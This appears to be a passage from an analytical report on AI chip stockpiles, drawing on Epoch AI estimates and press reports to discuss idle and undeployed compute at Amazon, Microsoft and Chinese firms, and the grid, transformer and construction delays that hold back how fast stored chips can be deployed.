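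Electricity contracts are another reason to buy early. AWS has an internal dashboard, "Secured Power at Risk", for power it has arranged but could still lose. Some agreements with grid operators are "use it or lose it", so a project that misses its deadlines may have to give up part of its supply. A company with racks ready can start drawing power as soon as the connection works, which makes such a loss less likely. Neither Amazon nor the press accounts give this as the reason for Early Rack Receipt, but the lower risk of losing power would considerably raise the convenience yield of a stored rack.

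Construction schedules are hard to predict. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein said that power permits, cooling, electrical equipment, construction and hardware all advance at different speeds. A company can't time its deliveries perfectly, so some racks will arrive before or after their buildings are ready. When rents are high, early racks usually cost the company less than late ones.

The need to have chips ready for use explains much of Amazon's buying, whether or not chips are a store of value. Microsoft also had trouble getting enough power. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company might have chips it couldn't plug in.

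### Keeping chips from rivals

A company might also buy chips to keep them from its competitors. Commodity traders have sometimes done something similar. Pirrong, an economist who studies market manipulation, describes how the Italian company Ferruzzi used its market power in soybeans in 1989, which raised the price for July delivery relative to the price for September delivery.

Wallstreetcn says that Amazon buys chips it can't use just to stop competitors from getting them first, but adds that competitors would probably have to leave them idle too. That weakens the explanation, because missing out on chips hurts a rival only if the rival has powered space for them. If power is what limits everyone, a company that wanted to hurt its rivals would do better to buy up electricity and sites.

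No single buyer is large enough to corner the market, either. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Microsoft accounted for about 21 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue and Amazon for about 9 percent. Amazon brings in about $3 billion of equipment a month through Early Rack Receipt, while buyers worldwide were already spending about $20 billion a month on AI chips at the end of 2025. Even if Amazon stored all of these racks, most of the supply would still go to other companies.

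Several large companies buying at once could still leave smaller ones short of chips. The five largest buyers take a little over half of Nvidia's data-center sales, and a neocloud with an empty, powered building may have to wait while they fill their warehouses. But that shortage would occur even if each large company cared only about its own supply. It would be better evidence of an attempt to deny chips to others if a company kept buying far more than its planned data centers could hold. Amazon has 44 gigawatts of data-center capacity in development, more than three times the 13.9 gigawatts it already operates, so it should eventually have room for the racks it buys.

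### Fear of losing access

Some buyers risk being unable to buy chips later at any price. Chinese companies have faced this risk since 2022, and it became more serious in late 2026. Nvidia told its data-center partners to sell at least 51 percent of their services to companies from outside China, according to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). Later in November, after a new US rule on chips, Nvidia hardware sellers told neoclouds that they would get no GPUs if any of the capacity went to Chinese firms, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

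Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that a rack of B300s cost as much as $2.8 million on the black market. Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips abroad or buy weaker ones that complied with US rules, but both options were becoming scarce.

In the theory of storage, an expected ban raises both the expected price and the convenience yield. A company that waits until next year to buy normally loses a few months of income, but if a ban takes effect first, it may also lose every later year of use. Buying early can therefore make sense even if world prices are falling quickly, because the company won't be able to buy at those prices after the ban.

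### What Chinese companies bought before the controls

The United States restricted chip sales to China in stages, and each stage left time to buy whatever was still legal. In October 2022 it restricted the A100 and H100. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, with slower links between chips, and the United States restricted those in October 2023. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, began to require an export license in April 2025. Epoch AI estimates Chinese purchases using Nvidia's reported sales of the models made for China and its A100 sales before the controls.

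The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s, worth $1 billion, for delivery that year, and another $4 billion worth of Nvidia chips for 2024. The October 2023 restrictions came before any of the 2024 chips were delivered. Chips on order were therefore much less useful than chips already delivered, which is a reason to take delivery early even if there is nowhere to install them yet.

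The same thing happened with the H20. The Information reported that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion worth in the first three months of 2025. The license requirement arrived in April, and this time the seller was left with much of the surplus. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion for H20 stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use.

Chinese companies also got chips after the bans. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is about a million chips. Epoch AI doesn't try to count smuggled chips, so its figures for China are probably too low. Smuggling also makes it harder to tell how much of China's later progress depended on chips bought before the bans.

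### Huawei's dies and memory

Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, stockpiled parts. A finished AI chip combines one or more dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculations) with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei needed both from abroad. TSMC was barred from making advanced dies for it, and the United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024.

In March 2025, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, reported officials' estimate that Huawei had obtained more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies made by TSMC, through other companies that ordered them on its behalf. Huawei's 910C chip uses two of these dies, so that was enough for about 1 million chips if none were defective. The following month, SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had also collected 13 million stacks of HBM, mostly from Samsung, which would be enough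 for about 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each.

On these figures, Huawei would run out of foreign dies first. But Chinese factories could make more dies and not yet enough HBM, so by September 2025 SemiAnalysis saw HBM as the main limit on how many AI chips Huawei could make.

Parts suit storage better than finished chips do. Parts of the same type are identical, and a factory uses them up as it makes chips, so they are more like the raw materials in Kaldor's theory than like machines. The export controls also protected their value, because many Chinese customers couldn't buy the new Nvidia chips that would otherwise have made an old Huawei die almost worthless.

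Huawei couldn't turn its whole stock of dies into working chips at once. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US Commerce Department official, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. At that rate, dies for a million chips would last five years. SemiAnalysis expected much higher output, but even at four times that rate, the stock would last more than a year.

### What DeepSeek did with its chips

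The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s in 2021, before the first export controls. High-Flyer used the cluster for its own research from the beginning. DeepSeek later said it had used A100s in preparatory experiments for R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025.

DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, on H800 chips. According to its technical report, the training run used 2,048 of them for 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 57 days of continuous work. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, more than a year after the United States restricted the H800. Because it already had the chips, it could train a leading model when it could no longer legally buy more.

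DeepSeek also worked around the limits of its hardware. V3 is a sparse model, and much of its training used 8-bit numbers to save memory and time. DeepSeek also wrote software to reduce the delays caused by the H800's slower links. These methods let it do more with the same number of chips, but the shortage still mattered. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

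DeepSeek's R1 performed about as well as o1, a model OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. Investors nevertheless reacted as if AI capabilities had suddenly jumped, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. DeepSeek surprised people by coming so close to the leaders with so little hardware. It had not just started using a hidden stockpile of chips.

### Idle data centers in China

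Other Chinese chips stood idle. In March 2025 *MIT Technology Review* cited Chinese press reports that up to 80 percent of the country's newly built computing capacity was unused. Reuters reported a few months later that Chinese data centers were using only 20 to 30 percent of their capacity. The monthly rent for a server with eight H100s had fallen from about 180,000 yuan to 75,000, or from roughly $4.20 to $1.80 per chip-hour.

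Rushed construction was a bigger cause than a lack of power. Local governments and inexperienced companies had hurried to build data centers, often in remote regions where electricity was cheap but customers were far away. Many had planned to rent them out for training, but demand was moving toward inference, which often needs a fast response. Some investors seem to have cared more about subsidies and cheap land than about AI.

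A country can therefore have idle chips and a chip shortage at the same time. DeepSeek needed large clusters with fast links, which it couldn't build from a few hundred chips in each of many distant buildings. Although those idle chips counted as a reserve, they were of little use for training a leading model.

### A jump, or steady progress?

The chips that Chinese companies bought early helped them keep making progress. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said in November 2023 that the company had enough chips to develop its Hunyuan model for at least a couple more generations, and in May 2025 he said it had enough for several more. Tencent was spreading its chips over years of work, as a company would if it wasn't sure when it could buy more.

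Companies have good reasons not to save a stock like this for one large effort. Developers learn from each model how to train the next, so a company that kept its chips in storage would fall behind in skill as well as in hardware. The chips would also make up a shrinking share of the world's computing power. High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s amount to about 3,300 H100-equivalents. If it had stored them until 2024, they would have had about 3% of the computing power of the 100,000-H100 cluster that Elon Musk's company xAI built that year.

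## How much computing power is held in reserve, and can outsiders tell?

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That leaves about 4 million H100-equivalents that weren't running yet, or 40 times the computing power of the cluster xAI built in 2024.

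Epoch AI estimated the number of idle chips, rather than counting them, by assuming that chips are deployed one quarter after they are sold. The chips running at the end of December were therefore the ones sold by the end of September. If the lag were two quarters, only 12 million H100-equivalents would have been running, and the reserve would double to 8 million. The estimate depends mostly on this lag, which few companies disclose.

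CoreWeave is an exception. It said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to start earning money from newly delivered hardware, and by late 2025 it needed only weeks. Epoch AI's September 2026 update, *AI Chip Users Documentation*, used a range of half a quarter to two quarters.

The lag includes assembly, transport and installation as well as any time in a warehouse, because Nvidia often delivers chips to a company that builds servers and records the sale then. Technical faults can make it longer. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200 installations by months after cloud companies had received the servers.

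### Why a growing stock always includes idle chips

In a fast-growing industry, a large share of all the chips ever sold were sold in the last few months. Suppose the total doubles every T months and each chip starts work L months after its sale. The chips running today are the ones sold at least L months ago. The total has since grown by a factor of 2^(L/T), so the running chips are a fraction 2^(−L/T) of it, and the rest are undeployed:

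Undeployed share = 1 − 2^(−L/T)

| Deployment lag | Total doubles every 7 months | Every 10 months | Every 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9% | 7% | 3% |
| 3 months | 26% | 19% | 10% |
| 6 months | 45% | 34% | 19% |
| 12 months | 70% | 56% | 34% |

In October 2026, Juniewicz and You estimated in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that the computing power of chips sold each quarter had been doubling about every nine months since 2024. If that continued, the total computing power of all chips sold would eventually double at the same rate. A fifth of the world's AI computing power could therefore be undeployed even if every company installed its chips within three months and none hoarded chips.

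Hoarded chips would wait longer to be deployed than installation requires. If the total doubles every 10 months, a wait of six months instead of the three needed for installation raises the undeployed share from 19 to 34 percent. On a total of 20 million H100-equivalents, the extra delay would leave about 3 million more undeployed.

Real lags vary from chip to chip, which lowers the idle share. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start work almost immediately, so the average wait is eight months. With a doubling time of 10 months, 38 percent of chips would be idle, compared with 43 percent if every chip waited exactly eight months. For any given average wait, the formula gives the highest possible idle share.

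The reserve has probably grown a lot since 2025. If the total grows 2.6-fold during 2026, in line with Epoch AI's latest estimate, it will end the year at about 52 million H100-equivalents, and a three-month lag would leave about 11 million of them idle. Sales also come in bursts, which raise the undeployed share for a few months even if companies install chips at their usual speed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second.

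### Who was using the running chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading AI developers used at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
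| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together used about 3.5 million H100-equivalents, which is 22 percent of the running chips if the lag was one quarter, or 30 percent if it was two. All five used about 6.1 million, or 38 percent with a one-quarter lag. The other 10 million or so had many uses, probably including recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, open-weight models, and AI for images, biology and robotics.

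The OpenAI figure is the most reliable. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 0.6 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2024 and 1.9 gigawatts a year later, and Epoch AI used the power needs of each type of server to estimate how many chips this capacity could support. As a check, Epoch AI divided OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud spending of $16.3 billion by typical rental prices and got 1.64 million H100-equivalents. Cloud customers normally pay for chips they can use, so the close match between the two estimates suggests that these chips were running.

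Epoch AI's estimates for Google and Meta start from what the two companies had bought and assume a deployment lag, so they can't be used to test that lag. On that assumption, about 31 percent of Google's chips and 26 percent of Meta's were undeployed. Google's undeployed chips come to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, roughly as much as DeepMind was using.

### Microsoft's missing chips

The best-known evidence that far more chips are idle comes from Microsoft. Satya Nadella made the remark about chips that couldn't be plugged in on the BG2 podcast, and added that the company was no longer short of chips, Notebookcheck reported. It lacked "warm shells", meaning buildings with power and cooling ready, according to *What if we run out of capacity*. The quoted remark doesn't include a number. Around the same time, Microsoft planned to increase its AI capacity by 80 percent in the year to June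 2026, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025), so it expected to plug in many more chips fairly soon.

In August 2026 the Guardian reported, based on internal documents, that Microsoft had about 2.2 million AI chips installed in mid-2026. Microsoft rejected the report, according to eWeek's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth* (2026). ServerNews' *Баланс не сходится* (2026), a Russian account of the investigation, adds that Microsoft had once aimed to install 1.8 million by the end of 2024, and that experts had expected about twice as many as the Guardian found.

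Ed Zitron, a technology writer who worked on the Guardian investigation, went further a month later in *Where're All The AI Chips?* (2026), writing that most of the GPUs were now sitting in inventory. He also argued that Nvidia's growth came almost entirely from speculative purchases of chips that take years to install. He cited a Bloomberg report that only about 2 of Microsoft's 12 gigawatts of data-center capacity were for AI chips, and accused Microsoft of misleading the public about how much it had built.

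Testing the claim about Microsoft requires an estimate of how many chips it had bought. Epoch AI cites Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Microsoft accounted for about 21 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue, which suggests it had bought about 1.5 million of those chips. If Nvidia then shipped 1 to 1.5 million chips a quarter and Microsoft kept buying a fifth of them, Microsoft would have bought 2 to 2.3 million by mid-2026, plus perhaps 200,000 to 300,000 older Nvidia chips and AMD chips.

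On this rough count, 2.2 million installed chips would leave no more than about 15 percent in storage, close to what the formula predicts for a three-month lag. The estimate could easily be wrong by several hundred thousand chips. But even if Microsoft had bought 3.5 million, it would have installed more than 60 percent of them. Zitron also said he could not confirm whether the documents covered all of Microsoft's GPUs, or whether OpenAI had a separate allocation. If the documents left out some installed chips, even fewer would be in storage.

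Microsoft probably fell far short of its target of 1.8 million chips. The research firm Omdia, which Epoch AI cites, estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia chips in 2024. Comparing that target with 2.2 million would therefore greatly understate how many chips Microsoft installed after 2024. The gap between 2.2 million and the experts' forecasts doesn't show that chips were in storage, because Microsoft may have bought fewer than the experts expected.

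The gap between Microsoft's total power capacity and the power its AI chips use is weak evidence that chips are sitting in warehouses. Zitron calculated that the chips in the documents represented 1.993 gigawatts, or about 900 watts each. But a server with eight H100s needs about 1,275 watts per chip, and Blackwell servers need more than 1,800, so his figure probably covers the chips alone. A data center typically draws about twice as much power as its chips, so the sites could need around 4 gigawatts. If Bloomberg's 2 gigawatts also refers only to the chips, AI takes up about a third of Microsoft's capacity instead of a sixth. Either way, most of the remaining capacity could be running ordinary servers for Microsoft's cloud business.

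Microsoft was also installing some of its newest chips soon after their release. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* describes an Arizona site with about 130,000 GPUs in four buildings, including two added in 2025 for GB200s.

### Could most of the world's chips be idle?

For half of all chips to be idle, they would have to take as long to install as the total stock takes to double, which is now about nine months. If installation took two years, 84 percent of chips would be idle. Only about 3.1 million H100-equivalents would then have been running at the end of 2025, fewer than OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI alone were using.

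Even a one-year lag is hard to believe for 2025. The stock of computing power roughly tripled that year, so with a one-year lag, only about 6.7 million H100-equivalents would have been running. Subtracting those three developers' 3.5 million would leave little more than 3 million for Google, Meta, China and every other cloud customer.

In Zitron's earlier calculations, too, Nvidia sold more chips than new data centers could hold. *The AI Industry Is Lying To You*, from the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, estimated that Nvidia sold about 1.6 gigawatts of GPUs a quarter, but that the data centers that opened in 2025 had only 3 gigawatts of computing equipment. At that rate, more than half of a year's chips would not have fit in them.

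OpenAI's capacity grew by 1.3 gigawatts that year, according to its own figures. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Anthropic added about 1.1 gigawatts and SpaceXAI about 0.4. These three would have used nearly all of the 3 gigawatts, although Google, Meta and many others were expanding too. The Anthropic figure is less certain because it relies on a leaked memo from OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival.

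In *Where are all the data centers*, also from Where's Your Ed At, Zitron questioned whether even hundreds of megawatts were opening. He pointed out that the property firm CBRE hadn't explained its figure of about 2.5 gigawatts of newly occupied capacity. But that figure covers only the main data-center markets, which don't include Memphis, where SpaceX built its Colossus data centers. A count of new buildings also misses chips installed in old ones, where owners can replace ordinary servers with AI servers if there is enough power and cooling.

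The best argument against a huge reserve comes from Epoch AI's document on AI chip users. If companies couldn't install their chips for a long time, they would eventually stop buying more, so years of strong sales suggest that they installed most of what they bought earlier. Epoch AI accepts that buyers may stockpile for a while to secure future supply.

This argument is stronger for 2025 than for late 2026, because sales may not yet reflect recent delays. High rents don't rule out a large stockpile either, since a power shortage would both raise rents and leave chips in warehouses. Amazon's stored racks show that some large buyers were taking delivery early. An undeployed share of 40 percent in late 2026 would require an average lag of about 6.6 months, which is possible. Nobody has published evidence for an average lag of several years.

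### Running chips with nothing to do

An installed chip may also be idle. Epoch AI estimates how many chips are available to each developer but doesn't try to model how busy they are. Other public figures cover only parts of the market. Customers were renting 90 percent of the A100s in Ornn's listings in September 2026, while Chinese data centers were reportedly using only 20 to 30 percent of their capacity in 2025.

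China's idle capacity is small by world standards. Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in *Weekly*, a newsletter about chips. If three-quarters of them had been unused, the idle capacity would have been about 870,000 H100-equivalents, or 5 percent of the chips running worldwide. If the world's running chips were idle just 10 percent of the time, their spare capacity would be larger, at 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

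In large training runs, even busy chips often reach only about 40 percent of their peak arithmetic speed, because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Better software can recover some of the lost speed, but it isn't available on demand. Stored chips would be slowed in the same way once they were running, so this doesn't change their share of total computing power.

### Chips that developers could reassign

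Chips in use for other work are a much larger reserve than idle chips. OpenAI divided its computing power roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025. If it had stopped serving customers, it could have moved nearly 900,000 H100-equivalents to research and training. Much of its research capacity was probably available for a large training run too, since most of its research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

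Google and Meta could do the same with chips that their AI labs don't use. The table compares these chips with the undeployed ones at the end of 2025:

| Chips | H100-equivalents | Who could redirect them |
|---|---|---|
| Undeployed worldwide, with a one-quarter lag | 4 million | Many separate owners |
| Google's running chips outside DeepMind | 1.8 million | Google, except those it has rented out |
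| OpenAI's inference | 0.9 million | OpenAI |
| Meta's recommendation systems | 0.8 million | Meta |

Google said about half of its machine-learning capacity went to its cloud business in 2025. Some of that capacity runs Google's Gemini models for companies, and some is rented to customers such as Anthropic. Google can't take back the rented chips without breaking contracts. Meta's recommendation systems help bring in more than $200 billion a year in advertising revenue, so reassigning their chips would be very expensive.

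Who controls the chips matters more than whose model they run. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, using up to a quarter as much computing power as OpenAI's own fleet, but OpenAI may be unable to move those chips to research.

Owners have already reassigned chips on a large scale. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. It also agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs to Google from October. These deals gave the renters a lot of computing power without adding to the world's total.

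### What outsiders can observe

Sales are the easiest part to estimate. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's chip sales by dividing Nvidia's revenue from each model by an estimated average price. This gave 4.3 million Hopper and 2.5 million Blackwell chips sold outside China by October 2025. The Hopper estimate was 8 percent above Nvidia's own figure and the Blackwell estimate was 15 percent below, but the total was only about 2 percent below Nvidia's. For Google's TPUs, Epoch AI relies on Broadcom's revenue. It is least confident about its estimate for Amazon's Trainium.

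Buyers' accounts are less useful, because large companies report their total capital spending but rarely say how much of it went on AI chips. Equipment that isn't ready for use often appears under "construction in progress", together with unfinished buildings, so a rise in that figure could mean more racks in storage or more building work.

Power capacity limits how many chips can run, but the amount of computing it supports depends on the type of chip. By Epoch AI's figures, one gigawatt of power for computing equipment can run about 690,000 H100s, or enough GB200s to provide about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

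Satellite images show whether a site has the cooling and electrical equipment to run more chips. Epoch AI used such images to estimate that Colossus 2 still had only its first 110,000 GPUs in January 2026. The method works best for very large sites. According to the Tech Jack Solutions brief *Epoch AI*, Epoch AI's databases of individual sites cover only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's total.

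An outsider has to estimate the reserve by subtracting the chips running from the chips sold, so a small error in either number becomes a large error in the difference. If 16 million H100-equivalents were running and designers had sold 18 million by the end of 2025 instead of 20 million, the reserve would be 2 million instead of 4 million. Overestimating sales by about 10 percent would therefore have doubled the estimated reserve. Epoch AI's ranges for individual chips are much wider than 10 percent, although errors partly cancel in the total.

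### What stays hidden

A rack in storage uses no power and needs no cooling. Amazon's $3 billion a month of GB300 racks is only about 600 racks, which would fit in an ordinary warehouse, and a satellite image of the roof would show nothing unusual. Server makers and distributors also hold chips, so even an accurate estimate of undeployed chips wouldn't show who has them. The largest buyers probably have most of them, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five US companies own over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power.

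Companies also disclose little about how they divide up the chips they run. Epoch AI can only estimate DeepMind's share of Google's running chips at between 32 and 67 percent. Published research is little help, because the largest developers publish less of their best work and many papers don't name the chips used, according to Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026).

Smuggling mainly hides where chips are. Epoch AI's world total already includes smuggled Nvidia chips, because Nvidia records revenue when it sells them. National totals are less reliable. If around a million restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, as the estimate by Nanos and colleagues implies, Chinese companies could have about twice as much computing power as official sales suggest.

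Leaks have so far revealed more about individual companies' chips than any of these methods. Internal emails revealed Amazon's stored racks, and internal documents revealed how many chips Microsoft had installed. But outsiders saw only part of each company's records. The Microsoft documents, for example, didn't show how many chips the company had bought.

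## How quickly could the reserve be put to work?

A rack of AI chips can start work within weeks of reaching a finished data center, but it may sit idle for years if the site has no electricity. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a filing for its share offering, how quickly the company can add computing power depends on electricity and "powered shells", which are buildings with a finished exterior and power supply but an unfinished interior.

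### From the warehouse to the first training job

Before a stored rack can run, its owner needs a site with enough electricity, transformers to lower the voltage, and a cooling system. The newest racks get too hot for fans alone, so workers connect each one to pipes that carry liquid past the chips. They then cable the racks together, because chips working on the same training job constantly exchange results. Finally, engineers test the chips at full load for faulty parts, install the software, and copy in the training data.

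| Step | Typical time | What can happen at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting the site to the grid | About 3 years in most of the US | Every step before switching on |
| Getting transformers and cooling equipment | 18 to 30 months | Grid work and construction |
| Building and equipping the data center | 12 to 18 months | Grid work and equipment orders |
| Fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network | About 5 months, within the building time | Work on other halls |
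| Testing and loading software | Days to weeks | Installation of later racks |

The grid figure comes from Fortune (2025). *AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites* (Anthony, 2026) quotes Anton McGonnell of the chip company SambaNova, who put the wait for power and cooling equipment at 18 to 24 months. Large transformers take about 128 weeks (29 months) on average, according to *Up to half of US data centers planned for 2026* (webhosting.today, 2026). *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, 2026) gives 12 to 18 months for a typical build. Epoch AI allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation. The testing time is a rough estimate because companies usually count testing as part of installation.

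Most of these steps overlap, so the total time is closer to that of the longest step than to the sum of them all. A company that started them all today would probably finish the building in 18 months, then wait another 18 for grid power. If the site is ready, only the last steps remain. CoreWeave's figures for the time from delivery to first revenue, three months and later a few weeks, are a good guide to how long those steps take.

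### The fastest known case

xAI built its Colossus 1 data center in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, Tennessee. In xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, the company claims that it finished the site in 122 days and then doubled it to 200,000 chips in 92.

Other evidence supports the 122-day figure. The investment firm BOND dates the first job across all four halls to 30 August 2024, and counting back 122 days gives a start on 30 April. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the first visible work to 24 April and shows 100,000 chips running by 2 September, 131 days later.

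The 92 days for the doubling are harder to confirm. xAI's own timeline gives 276 days from groundbreaking to 200,000 chips, which leaves 154 for the doubling. Epoch AI's dates give 168 days, ending on 17 February 2025. xAI may have left out a gap between the two phases, or stopped counting when workers had installed the chips but not yet switched them all on.

Most of the 122 days went into preparing the site rather than installing the racks. NVIDIA (2024) reported that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived, though not necessarily on all 100,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that xAI brought about 75,000 chips into use between 11 August and 2 September, or about 3,400 a day.

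xAI saved time by using an existing building and by not waiting for the grid. Utilities had told the company that a connection would take years, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, so it brought in mobile gas generators. At the peak, the site had 35 gas turbines, more than twice the 15 in its original permit. In May 2025 the grid supplied 150 megawatts, but by Epoch AI's estimate the computing equipment alone could draw 278. On-site generators had to cover the difference.

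xAI used the same approach at Colossus 2, in a nearby warehouse. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, counted enough cooling for 200 megawatts after about six months, and wrote that Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI had needed 15 months to do the same. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* has the first 110,000 GB200s running by 19 October 2025, almost eight months after land clearing began. Later phases went faster. Between early April and mid-June 2026, the site doubled from about 556,000 to 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

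### Could other companies copy it?

In May 2026, Colossus 2 had no grid power and ran on about 59 mobile turbines across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators had let xAI run turbines for up to 12 months without a permit. Civil rights and environmental groups sued in April, and xAI responded that its data centers "cannot currently function" without the turbines. xAI says in its *Greater Memphis Area Site Updates* that it has agreed to remove all 69 temporary turbines by July 2027 and is building a permitted 1.2-gigawatt plant to replace them.

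A company that copied this would therefore need tolerant regulators and turbines, and xAI had already taken many of the turbines available to rent. Solaris, xAI's main supplier, owned about 600 megawatts of turbines in 2025. About 400 of those megawatts served xAI, which also accounted for two-thirds of Solaris's orders.

The world's undeployed chips may have about ten times the computing power of Colossus 2. Powering them all the same way would take roughly 13 gigawatts of generators, so xAI's record as a single determined company is a poor guide to how quickly the whole reserve could be deployed.

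Many of these chips are also already on their way to a site. If chips wait three months on average, companies normally switch on roughly the whole reserve every three months, and new deliveries replace it. The computing capacity in use then grows quickly but doesn't jump. It would jump only if the same obstacle held up many chips and companies then switched them on at about the same time.

### Ordinary projects and the delays of 2026

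Most large projects take much longer than Colossus. Building OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, takes around two years and a few thousand construction workers, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that the very large sites Epoch AI tracks take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation.

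Grid connections cause some of the longest waits. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports waits of 7 to 10 years in several metropolitan areas. In Texas, the governor ordered an audit of every data center project seeking a connection. The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the audit put 49.8 gigawatts of projects at risk, about a fifth of the US total under development, according to Data Center World's *Data Center Digest*.

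Electrical equipment accounts for less than 10 percent of a data center's cost, but one late part can stop the whole project, as Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled* points out. The average wait for a large transformer, 128 weeks, doesn't seem to have changed much from the 24 to 30 months that webhosting.today gives for the years before 2020. But one major US manufacturer has disclosed a five-year wait, and Knuhtsen and colleagues report three to five years for a single transformer component.

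Skilled workers are scarce too. Companies have paid inflated wages in Abilene and housed workers on site. Some now order prefabricated sections, which take fewer skilled workers to assemble.

Analysts disagree about how much all this has slowed construction. The data firm Sightline Climate estimated in February 2026 that up to half of the world's data centers due that year could be late, and that up to 11 gigawatts of capacity showed no sign of construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues of SemiAnalysis replied that Sightline had counted speculative projects that were never going to open in 2026. SemiAnalysis's own forecast of what hyperscalers would build for themselves in North America had changed by only about 1 percent in six months.

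SemiAnalysis sells that forecast, so it has an interest in defending it. But its argument is convincing when applied to stored chips. Companies rarely take delivery of racks for a building before construction starts, so delays to unstarted projects would leave few chips in storage.

Delays at nearly finished buildings leave many more chips unused. In March 2025, the developer of a New Jersey site for the neocloud Nebius planned to deliver the first 50 megawatts in four months. Late equipment added two months, and installing the cooling and electrical systems took much longer than putting up the walls. SemiAnalysis estimates that the job took 10 to 11 months, which was still fast for the industry.

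On CoreWeave's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), its finance chief said a developer's late delivery had directly caused the value of equipment and buildings not yet in service to grow by $2.8 billion in three months, to $6.9 billion. Constellation Research's *CoreWeave's great AI infrastructure race* reports that CoreWeave's Mike Intrator said there was "plenty of power" and that the real challenge was the powered shell. Many of the chips held up this way will need months more, but few will need years.

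### Why a stored rack may not fit

An owner whose new building is late can't simply move its racks to an older one. Fusion Worldwide's *The real bottleneck in AI infrastructure isn't the GPU* puts a typical rack at about 8 kilowatts before the AI boom, 120 to 132 for Blackwell, and 180 to 220 for Rubin. A hall built for 125 of the old racks has about one megawatt for computing equipment. That is enough electricity for seven Blackwell racks, but the hall's wiring can't deliver 132 kilowatts to a single rack, and its fans can't remove that much heat from one.

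McGonnell, whose company sells air-cooled racks for older buildings, told Anthony that new racks may need stronger floors as well. Suitable buildings are also rarely empty. The property firm JLL put the vacancy rate for North American data centers at 1 percent in the first half of 2026.

Designers plan each data center for a particular generation of chips. A hall with 13.2 megawatts could run 100 Blackwell racks at 132 kilowatts each, or 60 Rubin racks at 220 kilowatts each if its power cables and cooling pipes could handle the extra load per rack. When Nvidia changed the GB200's design, the developer Core Scientific had to change its plans too, and cited this as one reason for delays at the sites it was building for CoreWeave.

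If a building opens a year late, its owner may prefer to fill it with Rubin racks, which do more work with the same electricity, and the Blackwell racks bought and stored for it will need another site. Air-cooled H100 servers are much easier to place, because an owner can spread them thinly through an ordinary data hall.

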